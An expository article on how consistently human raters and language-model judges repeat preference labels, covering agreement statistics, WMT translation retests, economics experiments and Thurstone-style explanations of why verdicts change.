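# Self-consistency of AI judges and human raters in preference labelling

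## Preference labels and how repeated judgements are compared

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person or language model judged better, or that the two tied. AI developers collect many such labels from people, and increasingly from language models, to train and compare chatbots. A person or model that judges the same pair of answers twice does not always give the same label. In an example from *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a language model compares two answers to the question "Compute 1+...+100", one a bare "5050" and the other the same number with the working shown. It picks the answer with the working, but when given exactly the same text again, it picks the bare number.

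Shi and colleagues wrote this example as an illustration, but real models do the same thing. Either verdict is defensible, since both answers are correct and a reader may or may not want the working. Verdicts can be expected to vary on a close pair like this one, where the two answers are nearly equal in quality. But developers usually collect only one verdict per pair, so they can't tell whether the judge would give that verdict every time or only half the time.

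### Where the labels come from and what they train

A rater is a person who gives preference labels or scores. Raters typically see a prompt, two answers and a scale. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so does not allow ties. Developers mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction. Many raters are paid professionals recruited by data vendors. Others are ordinary users. For example, Lambert reproduces a pair of answers, very close in content, that ChatGPT once offered for comparison.

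A judge is a language model that does the rater's job. One widely used prompt comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. The prompt instructs the model to be impartial, to weigh qualities such as accuracy and depth, to ignore the order and length of the answers, to write a short explanation, and to finish with a code for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Some developers instead have a judge score several answers one at a time, then pair the top-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. Judges are far cheaper than raters, and according to Lambert, academic studies find that judges' labels work about as well as human labels in training, though the leading laboratories still guard their human labels as a competitive advantage.

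Lambert warns that the "chosen" answer in a preference dataset is only better than the other answer offered, and both may be wrong.

The labels then train a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, a score, for any answer. Developers train the chatbot in turn to write answers that score highly. The link between labels and scores is a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

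P(A beats B) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. During training, each label adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability that the current scores assign to that label. At a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for one favouring B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. If 73 of 100 labels on this pair favour A, the total is smallest at a gap of about 1.

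So the formula already allows for 27 labels in 100 favouring B, but it doesn't explain why they do. It may be that 27 raters in 100 always prefer B and the rest always prefer A, in which case a rater who sees the pair again will repeat the verdict. Or all 100 raters may waver, each picking B 27% of the time, in which case the chance of a repeat is 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. A dataset with one label per person per pair fits both explanations equally well, and the only way to distinguish them is to ask the same person again.

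### Five properties that go by the name of consistency

Researchers who repeat judgements have not agreed on terms for what they find. In the MT-Bench paper, "consistency" means that a judge gives the same result when the two answers swap places. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, use "self-consistency" for how often single runs match the majority of runs. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, reviewed the literature on "reliability" and found that some papers used the word to mean agreement with humans, others used it to mean accuracy, and many did not define it.

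An invented example shows how the meanings differ. One prompt has three answers, A, B and C, and the answer key ranks A above B and B above C. An AI judge and a human rater each label all three pairs, label them again with nothing changed, and then label them a third time with the two answers in each pair reversed. Each cell names the winning answer.

| Pair, in the order shown | Judge, 1st time | Judge, 2nd time | Judge, reversed | Rater, 1st time | Rater, 2nd time | Rater, reversed | Answer key |
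|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | A | A | B | A | A | A | A |
| B then C | B | B | C | B | C | B | B |
| C then A | C | C | A | A | A | A | A |

Self-agreement is the probability that two exact repeats give the same verdict, where an exact repeat has the same rater or judge, pair, order and instructions. The judge repeats its verdict on all three pairs. The rater changes on B and C, so the figure is two out of three. For people, self-agreement is usually called intra-annotator agreement. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency is Key* that language researchers rarely report it, although people in their own experiments gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time. When a judge does an exact repeat, only the model's random choice of words can vary, and researchers can nearly eliminate that variation by setting a parameter called temperature to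 zero. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty object that identical outputs obtained this way prove little, because they repeat one fixed result without showing how firm the verdict is.

Swap consistency is how often the same answer wins when the order of the two answers is reversed. In the table, the judge scores zero out of three because it always picked whichever answer came first. The rater scores three out of three when the reversed sitting is compared with the first, but two out of three when it is compared with the second. A labeller whose choices vary on repetition will fail some swap tests without favouring either position, so Shi and colleagues measure stability under repetition before they measure the effect of order. Some studies run the two tests together. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale,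 then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than a point, which suggests that neither the delay nor the order had a large effect. Had the ratings moved a lot, it would have been unclear whether the delay or the order was the cause.

Preferences are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The judge's verdicts are not transitive, because A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. The rater's verdicts are transitive in both sittings, even though the ranking changes from A, B, C to A, C, B. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the judge's verdicts, since A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's. Lambert lists this as one way practice differs from theory, because the preferences people report may not be transitive.

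Inter-rater agreement is how often two raters or judges give the same verdict on the same pair. The judge and the rater match on two pairs out of three the first time. High self-agreement does not guarantee high inter-rater agreement. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same material three times and gave identical scores on 94% of items, but its agreement with a second judge was only 0.627 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

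Accuracy is how often a verdict matches a reference label taken as correct, so it can be interpreted only if the reference is named. Measured against the answer key, the rater gets three out of three the first time and two out of three the second. The judge gets two out of three in the original order and one out of three in reverse, an average of half, as must any judge that looks only at position. The judge is therefore less accurate than the rater, despite its perfect self-agreement.

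A judge can be highly consistent and still be biased by the order in which it sees the responses. Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges repeatedly on MT-Bench, and the most consistent, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. When the researchers showed it every pair in both orders, it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time. A judge unaffected by order would have done so 50% of the time.

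Measurement theory distinguishes systematic error from random error. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings are perfectly repeatable but always wrong. This error is systematic because it recurs on every reading, so averaging doesn't remove it. The rater's slip on B and C is random error, which changes from one repeat to the next and averages out. Exact repeats can reveal random error but not systematic error.

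### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs of answers on which two sets of verdicts match, whether the sets come from two labellers or from one labeller on two occasions. Even this measure depends on how ties are handled. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, three judge models compared the same pairs of answers. Any two judges agreed on 66% to 76% of pairs when a tie counted as a verdict, and on 82% to 91% when the researchers excluded pairs that either judge had called a tie.

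Luck is the other complication. Two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect if each labeller kept its usual mix of verdicts but handed them out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck.

Suppose a judge labels 100 pairs twice. In each run it picks the first-shown answer 80 times and the second-shown answer 20 times, and the two runs match on 80 pairs. Two unrelated runs with that mix would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each run had split 50 to 50, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. Kappa is undefined for the judge in the table, which always picks the first answer, because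 p_o and p_e are both 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models each judge 29 pairs many times, then compared the models' majority verdicts. The verdicts matched on 22 pairs (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement.

Norman and colleagues report that the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human labels on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, with a kappa of only 0.511. Chance agreement accounts for only part of this gap, although they attribute all of it to chance. They describe the human labels as evenly spread over three verdicts, which puts chance agreement at one third, and correcting 0.849 for that gives 0.77. The raw figure excludes pairs that humans called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

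Kappa compares two sets of verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, compares any number, works on ordered scales and allows missing labels, so studies with three or more runs tend to use it. *Rating Roulette* (2025), for instance, reports alphas of 0.265 and 0.507 for two judges that each judged MT-Bench three times, both below the usual threshold of 0.8 for good agreement.

### The intraclass correlation for scores

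Some raters and judges score each answer, say from 1 to 10, instead of choosing between two. Counting only identical scores as consistent would be too strict, because an 8 followed by a 9 is a smaller change than an 8 followed by a 2. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. If the answers' average scores have a variance of 4, and repeated scores for a single answer have a variance of 1 around their average, the intraclass correlation is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

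The intraclass correlation depends on the answers being scored as well as on the scorer. Yagubyan had each of the two OpenAI models score every answer 50 times and obtained correlations of 0.58 for one model and 0.77 for the other. The answers were nearly all good, averaging above 9 out of 10, and because they differed so little in quality, the correlations were lower. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. With the same variation between repeated scores, a mixed batch of answers whose quality had a standard deviation of 2 points would give an intraclass correlation of 0.92.

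It also matters whether the figure describes a single score or an average of several. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports 0.996 for the average of nine human raters. By a standard formula, if single scores have correlation ρ, the average of k scores has correlation kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). The reported 0.996 therefore corresponds to about 0.97 for a single rater, so these raters did agree closely. But the same formula raises the mediocre single-score correlation of 0.58 to 0.93 for an average of nine, so a paper that reports only the averaged figure can make quite noisy raters look excellent.

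### The minority share

When the same pair is labelled many times, the natural summary is the minority share, which is the fraction of labels that differ from the most common verdict. If a judge labels a pair 50 times and picks A 43 times and B 7 times, the minority share is 7/50 = 0.14. Yagubyan calls the minority share the flip rate. Shi and colleagues subtract it from one, average over pairs and call the result repetition stability.

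If the minority share on a pair is 0.14, the chance that two runs differ is 0.24. Two runs differ if the first gives A and the second gives B, which has probability 0.86 × 0.14, or if the first gives B and the second gives A, which has the same probability. In general, with two possible verdicts and a minority share of m, the chance that two runs differ is 2m(1 − m). Self-agreement on this pair is therefore 0.76. The minority share is how often a single run departs from the judge's usual verdict. Yagubyan conflates the two measures, concluding from a mean minority share of 13.6% that about one verdict in seven would change on a re-run.

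With two verdicts the minority share cannot exceed one half, because past that point the minority becomes the majority. Ties change this. With three verdicts on offer, the most common one needs only a little over a third of the runs, so the minority share can climb to nearly two thirds. The most unstable pair in Yagubyan's data had a minority share of 56%, which means that the leading verdict took just 22 of 50 runs. If the other 28 split into, say, 15 for the other answer and 13 ties, two runs would differ about 65% of the time. (The general rule is to square each verdict's share, add the squares and subtract the sum from one.)

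Most papers report only the average over all pairs, which hides how inconsistency is distributed among them. For example, two sets of 100 pairs could both have an average minority share of 14%. In the first, every pair has a minority share of 0.14. In the second, 72 pairs never change and the other 28 are equally likely to go either way. Two runs would differ on about 24 pairs in the first set and about 14 in the second, so Yagubyan's reading of the average would hold only in a case like the second. Taking the majority of three runs would reduce departures from the usual verdict in the first set from 14% to about 5%. It would not help in the second set, because the majority verdict on those 28 pairs would still be equally likely to go either way.

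Yagubyan's data look more like the second set. The median minority share was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, far below the mean, and the verdict never changed on more than a quarter of the pairs. The unstable pairs are harder to interpret because Yagubyan shuffled which answer came first from trial to trial, so the trials were not exact repeats. Under that design, a judge that always picks the first answer shown would have a minority share near one half on every pair, even though its self-agreement on exact repeats would be 100%.

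## How often people change their answer on a repeated comparison

The largest collection of repeated human comparisons of machine-written text is older than chatbots and comes from the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly competition between translation programs that began in 2006. The organisers recruited annotators to compare the competing translations, and some annotators saw the same translations twice.

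### Ranking the same translations twice

Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2013) describe the usual procedure in *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*. An annotator saw a sentence in its original language, a professional translation of it, and five machine translations in random order, then ranked the five from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave a verdict on ten pairs of translations, either that one was better or that they tied. When an annotator saw the same pair again, the organisers checked whether the verdicts matched. These were not quite exact repeats, because the order on the screen varied.

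In 2013, researchers from the competing teams made about 280,000 pairwise judgements over three weeks. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, made another 664,000. *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) lists Cohen's kappa for 2013 and four other years, averaged over language pairs.

| Year | Self-agreement (kappa) | Inter-rater agreement (kappa) |
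|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.583 | 0.395 |
| 2012 | 0.407 | 0.330 |
| 2013, everyone | 0.479 | 0.260 |
| 2013, researchers only | 0.560 | 0.403 |
| 2013, paid workers only | 0.464 | 0.251 |
| 2014 | 0.522 | 0.367 |
| 2015 | 0.595 | 0.405 |

About a quarter of the 2013 verdicts were ties, so two verdicts would match by chance roughly 35% of the time. At that rate, the lowest yearly self-agreement in the table (a kappa of 0.407) means that annotators repeated their verdict on about 61% of pairs, and the highest (0.595) means about 74%. They changed their answer on the other 26% to 39% or so, which includes moves from "better" to "tied" as well as reversals. Two different annotators matched on about 52% to 61% of pairs.

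Self-agreement varied more for individual language pairs than the averages show. For German-to-English translation, it was 0.344 in 2014 and 0.801 in 2015. The 2014 figure is lower than the inter-rater kappa for the same pair, 0.368, which would mean that annotators agreed with other people more than with themselves. A shortage of repeated comparisons is a more likely explanation. In 2012 the Spanish-to-English annotators had a perfect kappa of 1.000, which the 2013 organisers attributed to "very little data". The 2012 average in the table leaves out Spanish, and including it would raise the average from 0.41 to 0.47.

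Vela and van Genabith (2015), in *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees*, counted how many sentences the researchers judging English-to-German translations in 2013 had ranked more than once. Only 12 of the 38 researchers had repeated any, and the number of repeated sentences ranged from 3 to 240. The group's self-agreement kappa of 0.649, the highest of any language pair among the researchers that year, is based on those 12 people.

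Vela and van Genabith then had translation students do the same task, with a tenth of the sentences repeated on purpose, and reported higher self-agreement than the researchers had, with a kappa of 0.745 in a pilot and 0.772 in the main study. The pilot figure, at least, is too high. Their formula for chance agreement adds the squares of three shares that sum to one, so it can't be below a third. They list values below a third for 10 of the 17 participants, one as low as 0.095, probably because they counted only the pairs on which the two verdicts matched. Setting chance agreement to at least a third lowers the average pilot kappa to 0.70 or less, which is not much higher than the researchers' kappa. The error doesn't affect the raw agreement rates. The 17 participants repeated their verdicts on 80% of pairs on average, and individuals ranged from 52% to 100%.

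### What raised and lowered the WMT figures

To estimate chance agreement, the organisers of the 2010 WMT evaluation assumed that the three possible verdicts were equally likely. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the data and found that annotators called a tie only 17% of the time. Correcting for this raises chance agreement from 33% to 37% and lowers chance-corrected self-agreement from 0.633 to 0.609.

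A check for careless raters distorted the figures more. The organisers had put the professional translation among the machine translations, expecting that someone clicking at random would fail to rank it highly. It beat or tied with its rivals in 96% of comparisons, so raters could easily repeat their judgement of it. Without those comparisons, self-agreement falls further, to 0.575, and inter-rater agreement falls from 0.454 to 0.403. The 2011 figures in the table also include such comparisons and are probably too high for the same reason.

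The 2015 organisers removed some of the closest comparisons by merging translations that differed only in capital letters, punctuation or spacing. Self-agreement rose to its highest level in five years, and the organisers attributed much of the rise to the merging. If they are right, the rise doesn't show that annotators became more careful.

Agreement is also higher for shorter text. In the 2010 data, excluding professional translations, agreement between annotators was reasonably high only for sentences of up to about ten words, and the median sentence had twenty. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* (2012) that, in an experiment at the 2007 workshop, annotators who ranked translations of single phrases had a self-agreement kappa of 0.74, against 0.62 for those who ranked whole sentences. When annotators instead scored each translation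 for fluency and for faithfulness to the original, self-agreement was 0.54 on both scales.

Graham and colleagues point out that the workshop had changed two things at once, since annotators went from two questions to one and from scoring to ranking. Either change could have produced the improvement, and one of them might even have reduced consistency, so the result doesn't show that ranking is more reliable than scoring. Their broader complaint was that researchers used these inconsistent judgments as the standard for testing automatic measures of translation quality.

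### Choosing twice between the same gambles

People may change their verdicts on translations because reading five versions of a sentence is tiring and confusing. Economists have tested consistency with a simpler task, in which a person chooses twice between the same two gambles. Each gamble is a few sums of money with their probabilities, so there is little to misread.

Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, found that people reversed about 32% of repeated choices. Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Violations of the Independence Axiom in Common Ratio Problems*, found a rate of about 27%. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 80 people the same 100 questions on two occasions, and about 25% of the answers changed.

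Those switching rates correspond to self-agreement of 68% to 75%, close to the range for translations. If people chose each of the two options equally often, chance agreement would be 50% and the kappas would be roughly 0.37 to 0.50. Long or confusing text therefore can't fully explain why people change their answers. But these experiments, like the WMT data without the professional translations, contain few easy decisions. Economists tend to pick gambles that are hard to choose between, because a gamble that everyone prefers would not help them test theories of choice.

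### Retests on answers from language models

Retests of this kind are rare for chatbot answers, even though developers have collected preference labels on a large scale. The most direct measurement comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered facts about them. The study had 87 usable participants and used questions from each person's ChatGPT history. One of three recent models answered each question twice, once with access to facts about the person and once without. Participants then compared the two answers on the usual five-point scale.

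Ten of the participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). A change from "much better" to "slightly better" still counted as a match if the winner was the same. If ties were as common the second time as in the whole study (18%) and the other verdicts split evenly, about 41% of comparisons would match by chance. On those assumptions, the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.46, well within the range of the WMT results.

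The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they should have been about as well qualified as a rater can be. The pairs were also not especially close, because for each participant the researchers had a language model screen 100 pairs and kept the 15 in which the remembered facts made the largest difference.

Participants who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The researchers concluded that the weaker preferences were too inconsistent to use, and kept only the strong ones for developing and testing their models. The difference is in the expected direction, but with only 46 comparisons in one group and 29 in the other, a 15-point gap could easily arise by chance. The overall figure would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way even if all 75 comparisons were independent, which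 they weren't because ten people supplied them.

Raters failed to repeat even their strong preferences about a quarter of the time. Preference strength is commonly discarded, so a verdict that a rater would repeat three times in four looks the same in the training set as one that is only slightly better than a guess.

Other recent studies collected several verdicts on each pair, but from different people. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators compare pairs of translations, including some by GPT-4. Three translators judged each pair, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24 for both Chinese-to-English and English-to-German. That is lower than the WMT inter-rater kappas for most years, probably in part because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Each translator saw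 the same texts under three sets of instructions, two of which involved marking individual errors, but none repeated the plain comparison. The study therefore can't distinguish differences in preference between translators from inconsistency in each translator's own judgments.

### How rarely researchers ask twice

In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of research on language processing for papers that reported self-agreement. They found 56 among more than 80,000, or less than 0.07%. Many of the other papers involved no human labelling, so the percentage overstates how often the measurement was neglected, but 56 is still a tiny number for a field that depends on human labels. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, where WMT had made the measurement routine. The papers that gave a reason for collecting repeats usually mentioned quality control.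 None suggested that a person's inconsistency might be informative about the item.

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own retest. They paid online workers to label 50 short texts in each of four tasks, then invited them back two weeks later. The tasks were to decide whether a message was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or neutral in tone, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to something. Of the 30 people who began, 16 finished both rounds.

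| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Tone | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Reference | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The least consistent worker repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%, so a few careless workers can't account for the result. Abercrombie and other colleagues found almost the same average, 74.5%, in an earlier study of hate speech with a similar delay.

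After correction for chance, overall self-agreement was only 0.23 (kappa), and agreement between different people was 0.04. The 2015 WMT annotators had about the same raw self-agreement, 74%, but a kappa of 0.595. The kappas differ because of chance agreement. Raw agreement of 74.2% and a kappa of 0.23 imply chance agreement of about 66%, so most of the labels probably fell into one category.

These tasks asked for a category, not a preference. The figures probably overstate how inconsistent people are on ordinary material, because the researchers picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They chose these texts to test a way of explaining disagreement. If people disagree with one another but each gives the same answer when asked again, the item is presumably a matter of opinion. If they also change their own answers, it is presumably ambiguous or difficult. Under this scheme,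 14.5% of the items were matters of opinion and 36.5% were ambiguous or difficult. To check the scheme, two specialists sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their categories did not match the pattern of agreement (p = 0.26), and they agreed only weakly with each other (kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task). The experiment therefore does not support the explanation, though it may still be right.

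### Memory, delay and easy pairs

A retest measures stability only if people judge the pair afresh, because someone who remembers the first verdict can repeat it. If a rater remembers and repeats the earlier verdict on 30% of pairs, and reaches the same verdict 70% of the time when judging the rest afresh, the measured self-agreement is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70, or 79%.

Many published figures may be inflated in this way. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, 15 gave too little information to work out the delay between the first and second labels. In most of the others, people labelled the item again in the same session. In the rest, the delay ranged from a few minutes to a year. For the WMT researchers in 2013, the delay between verdicts was at most three weeks and may often have been much shorter.

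Only two of the 56 papers tested the effect of delay directly. Li and colleagues (2010) had people match the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, then do it again after one week, two weeks or a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) collected repeated ratings of the emotional tone of words and phrases, a few minutes to a few days apart. In both studies, consistency fell as the delay grew.

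Fading memory would produce this pattern, but so would real changes of mind, which also accumulate with time. A single retest can't distinguish them. Several retests at different delays might, because once people have forgotten their first verdicts, any further fall in consistency must have another cause. Li and colleagues found consistency still falling at one month, when people had probably forgotten how they first matched up the words of a sentence. For preference labels, a delay of several days seems a reasonable compromise, and the three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and the two weeks in Abercrombie and colleagues' study are both defensible. Neither study repeated the test at a second delay, so the size of the memory effect in their figures is unknown.

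Delay also causes participants to drop out. Only 10 of the 87 people in one study and 16 of the 30 in the other supplied repeated labels. If those who return are more conscientious than those who don't, the results overstate how consistent raters are in general.

The mix of easy and hard pairs affects self-agreement at least as much as memory does. If raters always repeat their verdict on the clear pairs but only half the time on the close ones, a test with equal numbers of each will show 75% self-agreement, although no individual pair has that rate. With twice as many clear pairs as close ones, the same raters would show 83%.

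Self-agreement approaches 100% on the easiest items. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert corrected the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents, which are full of stock phrases. Sixty-four word sequences came up again weeks or months later, and the expert's decisions matched at least 99% of the time on every measure. The paper treats this as an upper limit, since stock phrases are the easiest part of such a text to label consistently. When people in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* rated the similarity of two identical answers, 46 of 48 ratings were the maximum. Checks like this can catch people who aren't paying attention, but they don't show how consistently an attentive person would judge between two good answers that differ.

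A self-agreement figure should therefore come with at least the delay between comparisons and some description of the pairs. Separate figures for close and clear pairs would be better still, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* attempts with its two strengths of preference.

### Why agreement between raters is a different quantity

Papers on preference labelling often report that two raters agree on 60% to 80% of pairs. This figure depends both on how consistent each rater is and on how much raters differ from one another, so it doesn't by itself measure how noisy human judgement is.

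The relation between the two kinds of agreement is simple when there are two possible verdicts. For a given pair of answers, let p be the probability that a particular rater picks A. Some raters may have a high p and others a low one. If raters are drawn at random and judge independently, then on average

self-agreement = inter-rater agreement + 2 × Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p across raters. Since a variance can't be negative, average self-agreement is at least as high as inter-rater agreement, and it can be anything from there up to 100%.

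In the earlier example of 100 raters who split 73 to 27, inter-rater agreement is about 61% whatever the reason for the split. If every rater has the same 73% chance of choosing the more popular answer, the variance between raters is zero and self-agreement is also 61%. If each rater always gives the same answer, the variance is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, and self-agreement is 100%.

*Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2015) describes two translations of one Czech sentence that WMT annotators compared 12 times in 2013. Four verdicts favoured one translation, two favoured the other and six were ties. These counts are equally consistent with annotators holding different fixed opinions and with individual annotators changing their answers.

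Studies that measure both kinds of agreement give a rough idea of how much disagreement between people comes from individual inconsistency. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, two different people disagreed 33.3% of the time, and one person disagreed with their own earlier label 25.8% of the time. So more than three-quarters of the disagreement between people would have occurred even if the same person had given both labels. For WMT in 2015, the equivalent share is about two-thirds. Both are loose estimates, because the WMT repeats were not a random sample and two weeks is long enough for some people to change their minds. They do suggest that, on hard items, a large part of the apparent difference of opinion between people comes from individuals labelling the same item inconsistently.

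Reliability figures for pooled labels are even further from measuring self-agreement. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a dataset of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, has a split-half reliability of 0.975 in one condition and 0.966 in the other. To calculate these figures, the researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves and checked whether both halves led to the same overall preferences. Like other averaged figures, these can be high even if individual raters are erratic.

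Graham, Mathur and Baldwin measured how quickly averaging makes scores more repeatable. They collected two full sets of scores from online workers for the same Spanish-to-English translations. The correlation between the two sets was 0.41 with one score per translation in each set, 0.76 with averages of 5 scores, 0.91 with 15, and 0.97 with 40. The formula for averages in the previous section, applied to the single-score correlation of 0.41, predicts almost exactly these values. The labels in a preference dataset with one label per pair are at the low end of this range, even if the dataset's overall averages are reliable.

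## Why the same person answers differently

In most retests on hard pairs, people repeat their verdicts only about 60% to 75% of the time. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have proposed at least seven explanations. An example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of why raters disagree with one another, helps to compare them. Someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Length and level of detail played a part in 38% of the disagreements the researchers sampled from one dataset and 44% of those from another. These disagreements were between people, but one person can also waver over length. Suppose a rater prefers the short answer on Monday and the long one on Friday.

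### Noisy perception of a fixed quality

The oldest of the seven explanations is that the rater perceives quality imperfectly. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), proposed that each item has a fixed position on a scale of quality, but that the quality an observer perceives varies around that position from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. He called the standard deviation of this curve the item's discriminal dispersion. The observer picks whichever item seems better at the time, so

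P(A beats B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)).

Here S_A and S_B are the positions of the two items, σ_A and σ_B are their dispersions, r is the correlation between the two fluctuations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

Suppose both necklace answers have a dispersion of 1, their fluctuations are unrelated, and the long answer is 0.95 units better. The rater will then pick the long answer 75% of the time, and self-agreement will be 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. On this account, the rater's taste never changed, but on Monday the long answer happened to seem a little worse than usual, or the short one a little better.

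Verdicts should therefore change more often on close pairs and on pairs that are hard to assess. If both dispersions double while the gap stays the same, the rater picks the long answer only 63% of the time, and self-agreement falls to 53%.

The correlation r matters because some fluctuations affect both items. Thurstone observed that someone in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both handwriting samples they are comparing. This shared rise cancels out in the comparison, so a mood can change both scores a lot without changing which item the rater prefers. Scores may therefore vary more than preference labels do.

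The Bradley-Terry model is nearly the same as the simplest version of Thurstone's model, with a logistic curve in place of the bell curve. Thurstone first wrote his equation for one observer judging the same pair many times. He then extended it to groups in which each person judges once, and thought this safe unless prejudices about some feature split the group. Preference datasets with one label per person rely on the same extension, and a liking for short answers is the sort of prejudice that could split raters.

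### Indifference and lapses of attention

The rater may instead find the two answers equally good and pick one arbitrarily because the task demands a choice. An indifferent rater should call a tie when the scale allows it, and should consistently choose either answer once it is slightly improved. For example, correcting a spelling mistake in the long answer would lead an indifferent rater to choose it every time, while a rater with noisy perception would choose it only slightly more often.

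People can choose systematically even between options they find equally attractive. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes experiments in which participants adjusted pairs of options until both were equally attractive, then chose between them in a later session. Participants tended to pick the option that was better on the more important quality, such as the more accurate typist over the faster one.

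Raters also have lapses of attention, such as skimming one answer or clicking the wrong button. These lapses should affect clear pairs as well as close ones. If a rater lapses on 10% of pairs and guesses on those, two verdicts on even the clearest pair will differ 9.5% of the time.

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) provides a good test of how much lapses contribute to inconsistency. Eighty students chose between pairs of gambles, answering each question three times with other questions in between. On six questions that had a clear winner, at most 6% of students changed their answer to any one question, which corresponds to a lapse rate of about 4%. On four questions without a clear winner, between 39% and 51% changed. Lapses explain little of the inconsistency in that experiment, but they may matter more for raters who read long answers for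 hours.

### Shifting criteria and preferences made on the spot

Perhaps the rater cared more about brevity on Monday and more about completeness on Friday, so each verdict was correct by the criterion used that day. If so, the rater should also have favoured short answers on other pairs on Monday, a pattern that independent noise on each pair would not produce. An instruction that ranks completeness above brevity should also remove most of the inconsistency.

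Slovic argues that people facing a complex or unfamiliar choice often have no ranking to consult, so they construct a preference when someone asks for one. In his account, the way they construct it depends on the form of the question.

Slovic's main evidence comes from gambles. In a Las Vegas casino, players considered one bet with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and another with a 2/12 chance of winning 79. They chose the two about equally often, but when they named a selling price for each, they priced the second bet higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher. His explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the sums of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

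People's preferences between two road safety programmes depended on how they were asked. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have picked that programme.

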